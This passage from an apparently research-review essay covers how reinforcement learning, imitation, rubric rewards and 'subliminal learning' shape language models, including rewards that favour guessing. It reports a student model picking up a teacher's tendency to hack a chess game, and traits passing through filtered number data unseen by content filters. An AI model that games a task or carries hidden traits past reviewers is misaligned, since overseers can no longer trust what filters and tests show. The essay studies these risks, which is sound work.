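| Knights and knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

The models already scored high on GSM8K, so they had little room to improve there, but they had more room on the logic puzzles. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models could not reliably tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones. They also could not rule out that the training prompts differed too much from the test problems.

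### From mathematics to other tasks

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how training on mathematics affects a model's other abilities. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Others imitated correct solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written in either its long-reasoning mode or its ordinary mode. The table gives average scores on three groups of tests. The non-reasoning group covers answering questions about a passage, following instructions, detecting made-up claims and common sense about time.

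| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, ordinary mode | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Two of the paper's printed averages for other reasoning, 45.2 and 60.0, do not match its individual scores, which average 44.1 and 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average in all three groups, while imitation sharply lowered non-reasoning scores. After imitation, the model scored about 2% or 3% on detecting made-up claims. Scores this low suggest that it often failed to answer in the expected format, in which case they would overstate how much it had forgotten. The untrained model answered only 10% of questions about a passage correctly, so some of the 18-point gain from reinforcement learning may also come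 from better formatting.

The imitated solutions came from a stronger model, so the experiment does not show that a model loses other abilities when it imitates its own correct solutions. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities much less than imitation did. A model that trains on its own outputs may also change less than one that copies another model's style, but they did not test this.

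*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. It found that reinforcement learning on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checking program. But a checking program's benefit for open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever the prompts, while a reward model helped more as the prompts became more open-ended. If the choice of prompts and reward hardly affects the gain in mathematics, much of that gain may come from abilities the model already had, as it did in the experiments with random rewards.

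Answer checking also works poorly for judging writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models optimised for open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text. It proposes a reward model that learns to recognise expert writing, which would be a new selector for writing and would not rely on gains from mathematics.

There is less evidence about whether gains in judgement carry over to other tasks. In the logic puzzle experiment, one round of training Gemma 3 4B on its own verdicts made it better at judging solutions to the training puzzles. The improvement could help the next round of training, but it does not show that the model would get better at judging essays or legal arguments.

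### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

Training on checkable answers can make models less reliable about facts. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes growing evidence that reasoning models make up more false claims, and reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline to answer a question.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, training favours guessing over admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0 for declining.

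Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could make models decline to answer over 80% less often. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, models largely recovered the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. With this training mix, declining earns more reward on average than guessing whenever a problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the guess is to be right.

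Other remedies improve factual accuracy by having the selector check it in the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) traces most made-up claims to errors in intermediate steps, and proposes a method that checks whether the available evidence supports each sentence. *KnowRL* (2025) also rewards factual accuracy during reasoning, and reports that this works better than rewarding final answers alone.

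### Grading by written criteria

Written criteria offer a way to extend checking to tasks without a single correct answer. A developer, or a model, writes a list of requirements for each prompt, and a judge model decides which ones a reply meets. If criterion j has weight v_j, and c_j is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + v_k c_k,

with weights that add up to 1. For a letter of condolence, the criteria might be that it mentions the person who died (weight 0.5), offers specific help (0.3) and avoids clichés (0.2). A letter that meets the first two would score 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that ordinary answer checking is the special case with one criterion, a match with the correct answer.

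Criteria are also useful when an answer key exists. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), researchers have used them to penalise bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. The survey also describes a study in which combining checked answers for closed problems with criteria for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Dividing quality into smaller questions makes each one easier to judge, but it also creates more chances for error. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria on a list right only about 60% of the time. With partial credit, a single error changes only part of the score.

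Missing criteria are harder to deal with. A letter could meet all three requirements and still be cold, and the score would not reward making it warmer. As *Judging Is Not Enumerating* argued, models that judge well may still write incomplete lists of criteria. Grading by criteria covers more tasks than answer checking, but it directly rewards only the qualities on the list.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

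Training can also transfer traits that do not appear in the selected outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), later published in *Nature*. In their experiment, summarised in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), they instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining sequences. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. When asked about animals, the student often named the teacher's favourite.

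The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could freely change all its weights, and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them.

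Earlier in 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They found it was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added part and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But for every size they had used the same learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. When Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest added parts transferred the trait most strongly. With 500,000 sequences, the trait also transferred strongly when they trained all the weights. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new sequences.

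Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. In one test, a student whose teacher had a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard message used in training, but in only 13% without that message. The untrained model did so in 9%. Other work has found the effect in models that process images. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a preference for a related colour.

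### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different original models. They also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point helps, which has a simple form for small changes. Let d be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J × d. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

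Δ = η × Jᵀ × J × d,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · Δ = η × |J × d|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher whenever their outputs differ at all, whatever the prompts are about. This does not guarantee that it acquires any particular trait. If the two models started from different weights, they would have different Js, and the overlap could be negative.

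Later experiments found that a shared starting point helps a trait pass from teacher to student but is not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small models that differed in their starting weights, training data or both. They measured how much more probable the teacher's animal became in its students than in comparison students trained on ordinary numbers. In one family of models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's original model exceeded every comparison student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median rise of less than one point. The largest rises between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

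*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this pattern. Adding such a vector could not induce a preference for some animals, and those preferences did not transfer. Part of the pattern is specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

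Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed every example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student model on 11,000 of the remaining answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%, while training on answers from a teacher not trained to count letters left it at 26.6%. A student from another model family did not improve. The best steering vector the researchers found reached only 48.8%, so a single vector does not fully account for the transfer.

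They also used number sequences to pass on a tendency to cheat at a chess game that the model could win only by hacking. The student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than sampled text. The letter-counting student learned only from sampled text, as models in most selection loops do.

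### What selection by content can miss

These results show a limit of filters that read outputs one at a time. A list of numbers may look harmless because the trait lies in how often the teacher produces certain numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the numbers, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in one family of small models and 5% to 36% in another. In earlier work with larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order matters more in some models than in others.

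The choice of examples can also carry a trait when the selector has written none of them. Logit-linear selection, one of the methods that Feng, Springer and colleagues tested, starts from an existing collection of paired replies, A and B, in which A is the preferred one. It scores each pair by how much an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", strengthens a model's preference for A:

score = [log p(A | x, s) − log p(B | x, s)] − [log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)],

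where x is the prompt. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs wrote about owls more often in their stories. A judge model with a hidden leaning could plausibly have a similar effect when it chooses between two equally correct answers.

The formula for one round of selection predicts that a trait unrelated to the selector's weights stays the same on average, so it would not reveal this risk. The prediction is true of the outputs the selector judges, but training on them also changes the model parameters that produce replies to every other prompt.

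A model that trains on a faithful sample of its own current outputs isn't copying a different teacher. The risk arises when the model that generates the outputs has acquired a trait that the model being trained lacks. For example, DeepSeek-R1's developers trained their base model on correct solutions from a later checkpoint. Those solutions could have passed on the checkpoint's bad habits even if they showed no sign of them. None of these subliminal learning experiments tested a full loop of this kind.

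Using a generator from another model family should reduce the risk, but the method would then be distillation rather than self-improvement. Developers can also test the trained model's behaviour, though a narrow test may miss the trait. Many of the student models that Feng, Springer and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when they answered everyday questions.
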